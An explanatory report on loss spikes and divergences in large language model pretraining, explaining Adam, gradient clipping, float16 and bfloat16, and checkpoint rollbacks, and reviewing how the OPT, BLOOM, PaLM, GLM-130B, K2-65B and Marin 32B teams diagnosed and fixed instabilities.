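# Loss spikes and instabilities in documented large language model pretraining runs

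## How a pretraining run is trained, watched and restarted

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its output depends on its weights, of which large models have billions. Developers set those weights mainly in pretraining, a long first phase in which a program runs the model on text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Pretraining SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens took nearly a month on 384 graphics processors, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*.

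During a pretraining run, engineers monitor the training loss, a measure of how badly the model is predicting. The loss normally falls fast at first and then slowly. In several documented large runs, it has also jumped, or climbed and stayed high, and engineers have had to restart from a saved copy of the model. Researchers have studied the causes for some years. A newer question is whether monitoring the loss could also show that a model has begun to compute in a new way, or only that its training has become unstable.

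### The training loss

For one batch of text, the training loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where N is the number of predictions in the batch and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next at position i. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 costs −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. Probability 0.9 costs 0.11 nats and probability 0.01 costs 4.6. An untrained model that spreads its bets evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8.

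The loss is an average over tokens, so a big change on a few of them barely moves it. If a model improves by one nat on one token in a thousand, the loss falls by 0.001 nats, which ordinary batch-to-batch variation would probably hide.

The model computes the probabilities from scores called output logits, one for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. They depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit doesn't change them in exact arithmetic.

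### Steps, learning rate and Adam

A batch is the text that the model processes for each update of its weights, and each update is called a step. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, used batches of 256 sequences with 512 tokens each, or about 131,000 tokens per batch.

At each step the computer calculates the gradient g, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The simplest update rule, gradient descent, subtracts ηg from the weights, where η is the learning rate. Teams usually raise the learning rate from near zero over the first few thousand steps (the warm-up) and lower it over the rest of the run.

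Most documented language model runs use Adam or its close relative AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, write Adam's rule this way:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t} \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

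Every operation applies to each weight θ separately. The first running average, m, smooths the gradient over recent steps, so the noise from single batches partly cancels. The second, v, called the second-moment estimate, tracks the recent size of the squared gradient. Dividing by its square root makes updates about the same size for weights with consistently small gradients as for weights with large ones. The corrected versions, marked with hats, compensate for both averages starting at zero, and ε, typically 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero.

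The settings β₁ and β₂ determine how many recent steps each average covers, roughly 1/(1−β). The usual defaults of 0.9 and 0.999 give about 10 steps for m and 1,000 for v. Wortsman and colleagues set β₂ to 0.95, which shortens the window for v to about 20 steps.

The difference matters when a weight's gradients have been close to zero for a long time and then jump to a constant large value g. With β₂ = 0.999, the first update is η · 0.1g/(√0.001 · g), or about 3.2η, and within ten steps the updates exceed 6η, because m catches up with the new gradient much faster than v does. With β₂ = 0.95, the updates never get much above η.

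### Gradient norm and clipping

The gradient norm is the length of the whole gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Teams log it beside the loss. They also cap it:

$$\tilde g = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}\right)$$

Gradient clipping scales the whole gradient down to norm c whenever its norm exceeds c, without changing its direction. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) described the method for recurrent networks, an older type. Wortsman and colleagues use c = 1.

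Gradient clipping gives limited protection under Adam. Adam divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients, so scaling all the gradients down by the same factor barely changes the updates. Clipping can still shrink a gradient that is large compared with recent ones, but a fixed limit does this crudely because typical norms drift over a run. *ZClip* (2025) shows gradient-norm spikes persisting in a one-billion-parameter model under a fixed limit of 1.

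### Number formats and loss scaling

Computers store these quantities with finite precision, and 16-bit numbers take half the memory of 32-bit ones and are faster to multiply. The three formats that matter here each split their bits between an exponent, which sets the range of sizes the format can hold, and a significand, which sets how closely spaced those values are. The bit counts below come from *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020), and the gaps and ranges come from *Comparing bfloat16 range and precision to other 16-bit numbers*.

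| Format | Exponent bits | Significand bits (including one implicit) | Gap between 1 and the next number | Range, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 8 | 24 | 0.00000012 | 83 |
| float16 | 5 | 11 | 0.00098 | 12 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | 0.0078 | 79 |

Float16 represents numbers more precisely than bfloat16 but covers a much narrower range. Its largest value is 65,504 and its smallest positive value is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The lower limit causes most of the trouble, because many gradients are smaller than that. NVIDIA's *Train With Mixed Precision* describes an image-recognition network in which 31% of the gradient values became zero when converted to float16, and training diverged.

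Loss scaling helps keep small gradients from rounding to zero in float16. The program multiplies the loss by a factor S before computing gradients, which by the chain rule makes every gradient S times larger. With S = 8, a gradient of 2⁻²⁶, which would round to zero in float16, becomes 2⁻²³, which float16 can represent. The program then divides the gradients by S before clipping them and updating the weights. In NVIDIA's example, a factor of 8 was enough to match training in float32.

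If the scaling factor S is too large, gradients exceed 65,504 and overflow to infinity. With dynamic loss scaling, the program skips the update and halves S whenever an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation) appears in the gradients. It doubles S again after, say, 2,000 clean steps. Repeated halving is a warning sign because it means infinities or NaNs keep appearing.

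Bfloat16 has nearly the range of float32, so it does not generally need this trick, but its values are coarsely spaced. Between 64 and 128, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so two output logits that differ by 0.2 may round to the same value. Adding a constant to every logit does not change the prediction in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16 it can erase the differences that the prediction depends on. Rounding can also erase small weight updates (1 + 0.001 rounds back to 1), which is why mixed-precision training usually keeps a main copy of the weights in float32 and does only part of the work in 16 bits.

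### Checkpoints, restarts and rollbacks

Every so often the program saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights, Adam's two running averages, and the run's position in the data and the learning rate schedule. If a machine fails, the engineers restart from the latest checkpoint. If they think the run went wrong before that point, they roll back to an earlier one.

Suppose a team saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and the loss jumps at step 12,340. Restarting from step 12,000 discards 340 steps, while going back to step 11,000 discards 1,340. The discarded steps are called an erased branch, and the steps that lead to the final model are the accepted trajectory. A published loss curve may show only the accepted trajectory and so omit the spikes that led to restarts.

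Replaying the same batches from the same state can reproduce the fault, so teams often change something when they restart. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) list the usual measures as going back to an earlier checkpoint, skipping the data around the spike and adjusting the learning rate. They regard these as treating symptoms, which seems fair, because if a run recovers after all three changes are made at once, it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

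### Spikes and divergences

A loss spike is a sudden rise of the training loss above its recent level. Some spikes recover within a few steps, some take much longer, and some never fully recover. A divergence is any rise from which the run does not recover without intervention, including a spike that stays up. A run can also diverge without a spike. Chen and colleagues trained two models of 404 million parameters whose losses were almost identical for most of the run. Then the loss of the model with the higher learning rate stopped falling and rose steadily until the end.

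Papers use these terms inconsistently. Bai and colleagues use "loss spike" only for a surge that subsides. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* divides spikes into those that recover quickly, those that recover slowly and those that do not fully recover. Chen and colleagues use "time-bomb spikes" for slow, terminal rises in loss that have no sudden onset. Wortsman and colleagues study only slow divergence, which they distinguish from spikes. A cause established for one kind of instability may not explain another.

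If engineers rewind a run to an earlier checkpoint when a loss spike peaks, they never find out whether the run would have recovered on its own.

### Mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a trained network computes internally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "mechanism" for the organization of a model's internal activity, and of the operations on it, that produces a particular behavior. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that there is no agreed formal standard. This report's working definition is that a mechanism is an identifiable computation inside the model that produces part of its behavior. A mechanistic change is the appearance, loss or replacement of a mechanism during training.

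The best-known example is the induction head. Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers containing many attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It gives each earlier position a score, called an attention logit, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that set how much information the head takes from each position.

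An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat …", where the head makes "sat" more likely. In small models this takes two heads in different layers. The first marks each position with the token before it, so the position of "sat" is marked as preceded by "cat". At the later "cat", the second head attends to the position with that mark and raises the probability of "sat". The rule works for any pair of tokens, so it doesn't depend on memorized phrases.

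To find induction heads in larger models, Olsson and colleagues feed in a sequence of random tokens twice, so that memorized phrases can't help. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes that token more likely. *some common confusion about induction heads* treats this behavioral test and the two-head circuit as separate definitions. The distinction matters for detecting change because a model could in principle replace one circuit with another and still pass the test.

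### What an alarm on the loss can mean

A loss monitor is a program or a person that watches the training loss and raises an alert or rewinds the run. At least five different events could set it off:

- A rounding fault. Chen and colleagues found that coarser arithmetic in the layer that produces the output logits brought their slow divergences on earlier, and that float32 there prevented them for as long as they trained.
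- An oversized update, which carries the weights past the region where the gradient was a good guide.
- Unusual data. Hugging Face's engineers noticed that one long, low-quality code file could fill an entire batch and make the loss spike.
- Broken hardware. Some faulty chips return wrong results without reporting an error. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, showed that such errors can produce brief spikes in the loss as well as lasting damage to the weights.
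- A mechanistic change. Olsson and colleagues saw a bump in the training loss at the time induction heads formed.

The first two are different faults with different remedies, though people often call both "numerical instability". Oversized updates can occur even in exact arithmetic. For a model with a single weight θ and the loss θ²/2, the gradient is θ. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 halves θ at every step. With a learning rate of 2.5, each step multiplies θ by −1.5 and more than doubles the loss, at any numerical precision. Adam can fail on the same function at learning rates far below 2, the limit for gradient descent. Bai and colleagues found that the loss first falls steadily and then rises abruptly. As θ approaches zero, the gradients shrink, √v shrinks with them, and the effective step η/√v grows until it is too large. Their derivation does not involve rounding, so higher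 precision might fix a rounding fault without fixing this one.

The monitor can also miss changes in a run. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) argues that many separate, abrupt gains can add up to a smooth loss curve. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that on real machines with defective hardware, the pretraining loss stayed similar while the weights drifted away from those of a healthy machine. Most monitors also look for rises in the loss, but a new mechanism that improves prediction should lower it.

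The question therefore depends on how often a loss monitor's alarms coincide with a mechanistic change, and how often mechanistic changes raise an alarm. These two rates can differ widely, and neither can be determined from the loss curve alone. Estimating them requires examining the model's internals independently of the loss, at checkpoints from stable stretches of the run as well as from around its spikes.

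## What the OPT, BLOOM, PaLM and GLM-130B teams recorded

Between late 2021 and mid-2022, four teams trained language models with more than 100 billion parameters and published some account of how the loss behaved during training. Meta trained OPT-175B, Google trained PaLM, the BigScience collaboration trained BLOOM, and Tsinghua University trained GLM-130B. Papers on loss spikes still cite these runs as the standard cases.

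Meta and BigScience put logs of their OPT and BLOOM runs online, while most of what Google published about PaLM's spikes fits in a couple of paragraphs.

### OPT-175B, November 2021 to January 2022

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains notes on a December 2022 talk by Susan Zhang of Meta. According to the notes, five Meta engineers had about 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for three months, and calculated that training on 300 billion tokens would take 33 days without interruption. They spent the first month on about ten false starts, partly because of a fault in the code that splits the model's arithmetic across GPUs.

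In November 2021 the team settled on a set of best guesses and began run 11, which also kept going wrong. Its later restarts give a good idea of how the engineers worked:

| Restart | What changed |
|---|---|
| 11.6 | Skip any batch whose gradient norm exceeds 1.0 |
| 11.7 | New portion of the data; weight decay from 0.05 to 0.1; β₂ from 0.98 to 0.95 |
| 11.8 | Weight decay back to 0.05; gradient clipping off |
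| 11.9 | Clipping on again; weight decay 0.1; learning rate down to 0.00006 |
| 11.10 | Attention arithmetic rearranged; a different activation function |

Weight decay in AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Skipping batches in run 11.6 helped little. The team changed ten things over the next four restarts, so even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to any one change.

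The two changes in 11.10 both target overflow in float16, whose largest value is 65,504. An attention logit is the dot product of two vectors, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. If each vector has 128 entries of size 30, the dot product is 115,200, which overflows to infinity, and dividing by 11.3 afterwards still gives infinity. One change scales both vectors down before multiplying them, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, about 10,200, and stays within the float16 range. Bekman and Foreman (2024) describe the same rearrangement for BLOOM's forerunner in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*. In the other change, Meta replaced the activation function GELU with ReLU. A common approximation of GELU contains x³, which overflows once x passes about 40, while ReLU only sets negative inputs to zero.

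Meta also stored the model's weights in float16, without the float32 main copy that mixed-precision training usually keeps. Neighboring float16 numbers near 0.01 are about 0.0000076 apart, so rounding erases any update smaller than half that gap. Lowering the learning rate causes more updates to be lost this way.

Run 12, which became the final run, started in mid-November 2021, and the instabilities came back. *OPT* (2022) reports that when the loss diverged, the loss scale also crashed toward zero and the norm of the final layer's activations (the numbers it outputs) spiked.

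A loss scale falling toward zero means the gradients kept overflowing even as the program shrank them further. A low scale also keeps the model from learning from small gradients. At a scale of 1/64, gradients smaller than about two millionths round to zero.

The team used the two signals to choose where to restart. They looked for a checkpoint at which the loss scale was still at least 1.0 and after which the activation norms would trend downward instead of growing without limit. The engineers could read the loss scale from the log, but they could only confirm the trend in activation norms by restarting and watching, so choosing a checkpoint must have involved some trial and error.

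Going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate let the run recover. The team also lowered the clipping limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.3 during the run, and tried several other things:

- They switched from AdamW to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no second-moment estimate. Learning soon stalled and they switched back. The trial could have been informative, since a fault that arises in Adam's running averages should vanish without them, but a model that has almost stopped learning may be stable for that reason alone.
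- They reset the loss scale. This rescued some divergences and not others, which suggests that a collapsed loss scale was sometimes part of what kept the run from recovering and sometimes only a symptom.
- They moved to a newer version of Megatron, NVIDIA's training software, and the pressure on the activation norms eased. The model and the data were the same, so some of the growth in activations probably came from how the older software did its arithmetic.

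Meta had also left some data sets out of the training data because they tended to cause spikes in the gradient norm of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. This is evidence that data can disturb a small model's gradients, but it is weaker evidence about the divergences at 175 billion parameters, which happened even with those data sets removed.

Hardware failures caused most of the restarts in the OPT run, which took roughly two months to complete 33 days of computing. In that time, they led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. From the difference between those figures, the team estimated that there were another 70 or more automatic restarts. Counting every interruption in the OPT log as an instability would therefore greatly overstate how unstable the training was.

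The OPT team never ran an experiment that could settle what caused the instability. Zhang told the 2022 workshop that the engineers had made most decisions by debating among themselves, without a formal process for experiments. According to Teague, she also called the failure to use bfloat16 an oversight. A second model, with 66 billion parameters, was even more unstable than the larger one, which is evidence against the idea that instability simply grows with size.

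### BLOOM and its failed forerunner, September 2021 to July 2022

BigScience, which Hugging Face helped to run, deliberately chose an awkward design for a separate model of 104 billion parameters. Its *Research workshop on large language models* describes an unmodified GPT-2 architecture with extra-wide layers, meant for learning how to deal with training instabilities. BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) contains uploads for this model from September 2021.

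Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* describes months of attempts to train a model that kept diverging, and calls the effort "a complete failure", but the engineers found two changes that helped.

The first was smaller initial weights. A network starts from random weights, and the software's default drew them with a standard deviation of 0.02. Bekman and Foreman recall that the 104B model couldn't get past its first few thousand steps until the team realized this was far too large. For BLOOM, whose internal vectors have h = 14,336 entries, the team used

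$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{3h}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{3 \times 14{,}336}} \approx 0.0048$$

A layer that sums h inputs of typical size 1, each multiplied by a random weight with standard deviation σ, produces outputs of typical size σ√h. With σ = 0.02 the typical output is 2.4, more than double the input size, and with σ = 0.0048 it is 0.58. Large signals early in training are risky in a number format that overflows easily.

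The second change was to add layer normalization after the embedding, the table that turns each token into a vector before the first layer. Layer normalization subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and then applies learned scales and offsets. This controls the size of the vector entering the first layer, even if its entry in the table has grown large. Hugging Face reports that the change made the 104B model's training much more stable.

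The idea came from *8-bit Optimizers via Block-wise Quantization* (2021), which did little to test it as a stabilizer. Its experiments compared versions of a 200-million-parameter model and found that layer normalization improved the model's predictions, but the researchers note that models this small don't show the instabilities in question. They lacked the compute for a large-scale comparison, since training one model of more than a billion parameters takes roughly 300 GPU-days and studying instability requires several random seeds.

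The extra normalization also lowered test scores. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two models of 1.3 billion parameters, one with the normalization and one without, both trained on 300 billion tokens. Across 27 tasks, tested without giving examples, the average score was 43.46 without the normalization and 42.24 with it. Random guessing scores 33.3, so the model with the normalization lost about 12% of the margin over chance. BigScience still used the normalization in BLOOM.

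BigScience dates the start of the main run to 11 March 2022. The run lasted about three and a half months on 384 GPUs. This time the loss curve was close to perfect. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* reports a single spike, which recovered within 200 steps. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every three hours, so the spike lasted at most about six hours. Hardware again caused most of the interruptions, with one or two GPU failures a week.

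So what made the difference? People from the project have given different answers:

- *BLOOM* (2022) blames float16 for the 104B divergences, as a hypothesis, and then states that bfloat16 "proved to solve the instability problem".
- *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* names float16 and data "that had a lot of garbage in it" as the main obstacles, and credits bfloat16, much cleaner data and the embedding normalization together.
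- Bekman and Foreman consider the smaller initial weights one of the crucial reasons.

The two models also had different shapes and ran on different generations of GPU. Because so much changed at once, the second run's success doesn't show which changes were necessary.

The order of events is weak evidence about why BLOOM's training went better than the 104B model's. The team discovered the smaller initial weights and the embedding normalization while still working on the 104B model, but gave that model up anyway, so the two evidently weren't enough in float16 on that data. That leaves the number format and the data as the most likely reasons, and the format could have helped specifically by removing overflow, as bfloat16 does. Proving this would have required a test such as training the 104B model again in bfloat16 on the old data, which would have been very expensive. If bfloat16 alone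 would have been enough, the embedding normalization reduced BLOOM's accuracy for no benefit.

*GLM-130B* (2022) compares the frequent loss spikes in its own model's training with those of OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, and attributes them to 16-bit training. This seems to contradict the record of a single spike in the BLOOM-176B run. The project's own log is the better evidence for that run, since BigScience uploaded it publicly every hour during training. The comparison does fit BigScience's 104B model, which used float16 and diverged constantly, so the GLM-130B team most likely confused the two models.

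### PaLM, published April 2022

Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, three times as many as OPT or BLOOM, and took about two months to train. It ran on TPUs, Google's processors, whose 16-bit format is bfloat16. The loss still spiked, even though the PaLM team used gradient clipping throughout. *COPUS* (2026) reports roughly 20 spikes for the largest model and *ZClip* reports more than 20, while Bekman and Foreman report dozens across the larger models. The PaLM team described the spikes as coming at "highly irregular intervals" and did not find the root cause.

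The team occasionally doubled the batch size during training, but this cannot account for 20 spikes scattered irregularly over the run. *COPUS* shows how a doubling can cause a spike. The learning rate goes up with the batch size while Adam's second-moment estimate still reflects the old gradients, so the updates are too large for a few steps.

The PaLM team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike began and skipped 200 to 500 batches, which covered the data from just before and during the spike. The loss did not spike again at the same point. Skipping that many batches for each of 20 spikes would remove 4,000 to 10,000 batches from the training data.

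This looks like a remedy for bad data, and the team checked whether it was. They took batches from around a spike and trained on them starting from a different checkpoint. No spike followed. They concluded that a spike needs a particular combination of data and model state, a conclusion that papers still repeat, among them *Reactive Optimizers* (2026). The reasoning is easiest to see laid out:

| | Batches from around the spike | Other batches |
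|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint shortly before the spike | Spike | No spike |
| A different checkpoint | No spike | Ordinary training |

The test shows that those batches were not enough to cause a spike by themselves, because the loss did not spike when training on them started from the other checkpoint. This counts against the view that garbage text alone causes spikes.

People sometimes conclude too much from this test, which doesn't separate the weights from Adam's two running averages. Both are part of the run's state, and either a fault in the weights or a stale second-moment estimate would produce this table.

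The "no spike" result in the top row is also ambiguous. By the time the restarted run reached the step where the spike had occurred, it had trained on about 100 other batches, so both its state and its data were different. The skipped batches may have been necessary to trigger the spike, or the run may have been so sensitive that almost any change in training would have avoided it.

The team ran too few replays to estimate how often a given batch would cause a spike, though enough to rule out the idea that the data always cause one. If a batch could set off a spike from one checkpoint in five, three replays would produce no spike about half the time.

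Chen and colleagues later tested batch skipping in far smaller models. Their program skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the average loss over the last 1,000 steps, and restored the optimizer to an earlier state. More spikes followed, each with a sharp swing in the average output logit. They concluded that the underlying problem is in the weights and optimizer state, and that individual batches don't cause the spikes.

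Their result is consistent with PaLM's record. PaLM's loss didn't spike again at the same point after skipping, but it did spike at other points, about 20 times in all, as one would expect if skipping avoided each trigger without fixing the underlying weakness. Meta's poor results with skipping in restart 11.6 are also consistent with this explanation, though that rule was based on the gradient norm and did not rewind the run.

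Some later teams still skipped batches but no longer assumed the data were bad. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes the training of Ling, a model with roughly 300 billion parameters. When the training program detects a spike, it skips the update and mixes the batch back in at a random later point, so the data aren't lost. Each batch that returns without causing a spike repeats PaLM's test on a small scale. If the original spike persists, the program lowers the learning rate.

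### GLM-130B, January to July 2022

The GLM-130B team kept using float16 and looked for the part of the model where the instability began. The team, from Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group, first tried to train the model in January 2022 and found that it behaved very differently from one a tenth as large. Its many problems included exploding gradients, random hardware failures and an inability to resume from saved optimizer states. That spring, the group tested its code on four makes of processor. The full run began on 6 May 2022 on 96 servers with eight GPUs each, and by 3 July the model had trained on more than 400 billion tokens.

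Loss spikes were frequent in GLM-130B's training and became more frequent as it went on. Two of the team's countermeasures resemble those of the other teams. It used DeepNorm, a form of layer normalization that scales up a layer's input before adding the layer's output and normalizing the sum, so that no single layer changes the signal by much. It also dealt with attention logits that exceeded the float16 range. According to slides by Tsinghua KEG (2023), the team divided the logits by an extra constant while they were in float16, subtracted the largest logit (which leaves the softmax unchanged), then multiplied by the same constant and took the softmax in float32. Three of the four teams rearranged their attention calculations to fit float16.

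*GLM-130B* reports that training collapses usually came a few steps after a spike in the gradient norm, and that the embedding usually caused the spike. Early in training, the embedding's gradient norm was often several orders of magnitude larger than those of the other layers.

A gradient spike a few steps before a collapse is a useful warning for a program that can react immediately, but less useful if the gradient norm also spikes many times without consequences. The spike doesn't necessarily cause the collapse, even though it comes first, because both could result from an earlier problem in the weights.

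Freezing the embedding would have removed its gradient altogether, but a language model has to learn its embedding. The team shrank the gradient instead. If E is the embedding and α is a number between 0 and 1, the model uses

$$E' = \alpha E + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sg}(E)$$

where sg ("stop gradient") passes its input through unchanged but tells the program to treat it as a constant when calculating gradients. The two terms add up to E, so the model's predictions are exactly the same. Only the first term has a gradient, so

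$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial E'}$$

With α = 0.1, the embedding receives a tenth of its usual gradient.

Under Adam, cutting the embedding's gradient tenfold from the first step onward hardly changes the embedding's updates, so the benefit probably comes from somewhere else. Clipping is a good candidate. Suppose the embedding's gradient has norm 100, the rest of the model's has norm 1, and the limit is 1. Clipping scales everything down a hundredfold, so the other layers lose 99% of their gradient at that step because of a problem in the embedding. Shrinking the embedding's gradient to norm 10 first lets the other layers keep about a tenth of theirs.

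*Reactive Optimizers* describes the same problem in an image-generating model. An AI agent running the training traced 17 of 18 gradient spikes to one embedding component. The agent then gave each part of the model its own clipping limit, so that a spike in that component no longer shrank the updates to the other parts.

The final run of GLM-130B had three loss divergences, all late in the run. Each time, shrinking the embedding's gradient further helped to stabilize training. A second possible explanation is that the change in α temporarily lowered the embedding's effective learning rate. When α drops in the middle of a run, Adam's second-moment estimate still reflects the earlier, larger gradients, so the embedding's updates are smaller until the estimate catches up. If the engineers also went back to an earlier checkpoint, as a diverged run normally requires, that may have helped too.

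*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) shows that a 546-billion-parameter run at Meta also had trouble near the end of training, with spikes around step 150,000.

GLM-130B complicates the case against float16, because its final run finished in that format with three divergences. PaLM, on processors built for bfloat16, had about 20 spikes. PaLM was also four times the size, so the comparison is rough, but bfloat16's wider number range evidently did not prevent spikes. Float16 probably causes some failures of its own, mostly overflows, in addition to those that occur in either format.

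### What the teams measured

All four teams watched the training loss. Meta also tracked the loss scale, the gradient norm and the final layer's activation norm. The GLM-130B team compared gradient norms between layers, which brought it closer than the others to locating a fault inside the model. Google replayed data from different checkpoints. BigScience published its training metrics during the run and compared designs by their scores on tasks.

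These measurements track the stability of training. An activation norm measures the size of a layer's outputs, which can change when the layer's computation doesn't, and vice versa. A gradient norm has the same limitation. None of the teams reported looking for mechanistic change, such as by testing for induction heads before and after a spike.

The engineers had little reason to study the models' internals during a spike. When a run on hundreds of GPUs diverged, they urgently needed to get it going again. The tools for studying internals were also very new. Olsson and colleagues published their work on induction heads in 2022, after Meta had finished training OPT-175B. Researchers later used OPT's saved checkpoints to compare what models of different sizes predicted at each stage of training, but this work examined the models' behavior rather than their internals.

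The PaLM team avoided about 20 spikes, and the model kept improving. This is indirect evidence that the spikes were not changes the model had to go through in order to learn something. If they had been, avoiding them should have held it back, unless the same changes happened later without disturbing the loss. The evidence is weak because nobody trained a second PaLM through its spikes for comparison.

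A proper check would need checkpoints from before, during and after a spike, but teams usually respond to a spike by rewinding the run, and they seldom have a reason to keep checkpoints from the part they discard. BLOOM's one spike is a better candidate because the run recovered and the spike spanned about two of the regular checkpoints. But each full checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes, and the run saved one every three hours for three and a half months, so keeping them all would have required nearly two petabytes.

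## What run reports since 2024 disclose, including faults the loss did not show

Since 2024, a few open projects have published the parts of a training run that teams usually throw away. Other developers, including some with much larger models, have published only a sentence or a few paragraphs about stability.

### Two long spikes in K2-65B

LLM360 publishes its models along with their training code, data and intermediate checkpoints. It trained the 65-billion-parameter K2-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens and saved a checkpoint about every 3.9 billion tokens (a little under 1,000 steps).

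LLM360 describes two major spikes in its notes to *K2 Loss Spike 2*. The first began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints (about 130 billion tokens). The team restarted from checkpoint 160, and the loss returned to normal. The second began at checkpoint 186 of the restarted run and lasted about 8 checkpoints, and the team rewound again. If each discarded stretch of training was as long as its spike, they total about 160 billion tokens, more than a tenth of the model's training.

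The later spike occurred before the restarted run had caught up with the abandoned one. Restarting from checkpoint 160 evidently avoided one spike but did not fix whatever made the run prone to them. Google had the same experience with PaLM.

K2-65B also had many short spikes, which did no lasting harm. The team observed that these usually came with large gradient norms, and thinks clipping kept the updates small at those steps. The long spikes included steps with small gradient norms, which clipping does not change.

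For every checkpoint from a spike, LLM360 also uploaded the corresponding checkpoint from normal training. Researchers can use these pairs to compare the internals of two models that share a starting point, only one of which went through a spike. *K2 Spike 1* lists ten checkpoints from the first spike, every second one from 160 to 178, which cover roughly the first half of the spike.

### Marin 32B and the spike that didn't recover

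Marin is an open project that discusses its training runs in public while they are under way. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 6.4 trillion tokens, with 33.6 million tokens in most batches. The *Marin 32B Retrospective* reports many more loss spikes than in the project's earlier 8-billion-parameter run. People outside the project disagreed about how serious the spikes were. The loss recovered quickly each time, so the team continued training and tried to make the spikes smaller.

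Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) dates the persistent spikes to about step 70,000, but the trouble started earlier, since the team was already tightening its gradient clipping at step 56,400.

| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Clipping limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Shrink any update more than two standard deviations above the recent average size | Spikes continued, perhaps less severe |
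| Before 80,000 | Skip such updates altogether | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Rebuild the optimizer's state from the last good checkpoint | Stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes |
| 80,000 | Replace AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer | Spiked somewhat later, then the loss kept climbing |
| 80,000 | Add QK-Norm to the attention heads | No more spikes |

The old clipping limit of 1.0 had done little, because the gradient norm was normally about 0.2 and could grow fivefold before clipping began. The team also logged the update norm, which is the size of the change to the weights after Adam rescales the gradient. The update norm always jumped before the gradient norm, and the loss usually jumped last. Monitoring the update norm would therefore have given earlier warning than monitoring the loss.

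*Marin 32B Spike Fixing* describes a spike around step 80,000 that the team calls the "Bad Spike". It was tiny in absolute terms, but the loss settled at a higher level than before. A monitor that ranks spikes by height might well have placed it below harmless ones. The team had also accidentally switched off its limit on update size for a few thousand steps before the spike, which may have made things worse.

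Marin finally fixed the problem with QK-Norm, which rescales the two vectors behind each attention logit, the query (from the current position) and the key (from the earlier one), so that each vector's entries have a root mean square of 1. In Marin's model each vector has 128 entries, so its length becomes √128, or about 11.3. The dot product is then at most 128, and attention's usual division by √128 limits the logit to about 11.3. Learned scale factors can raise that limit, but long query and key vectors alone can no longer make the logits explode.

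The team started from the weights at step 80,000 and brought the learning rate back up over 1,000 steps. The loss was worse at first but recovered within 200 to 300 steps, which is about 6.5 billion tokens according to the earlier write-up or 10 billion according to the retrospective. The next 80,000 steps had no spikes.

This is better evidence about a cause than anything in the records of OPT or BLOOM, because all three attempts started from the same checkpoint and the two that left the attention heads unchanged failed within thousands of steps. The brief drop in learning rate can hardly explain the third attempt's 80,000 stable steps. Marin concludes that the instability was in the attention layers and not in the optimizer's state, which seems right for this run. This doesn't show that every large model needs QK-Norm, since Marin's own trials at 22 and 70 billion parameters were stable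 without it. The team also notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it.

OLMo 2, an open model family whose 32-billion-parameter model has the same dimensions as Marin's, also uses QK-Norm. Its developers added QK-Norm and moved other normalization layers at the same time. *QK-Norm*, a short explainer, reproduces their comparison of training stability and notes that the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Marin's restart comes closer to testing QK-Norm alone.

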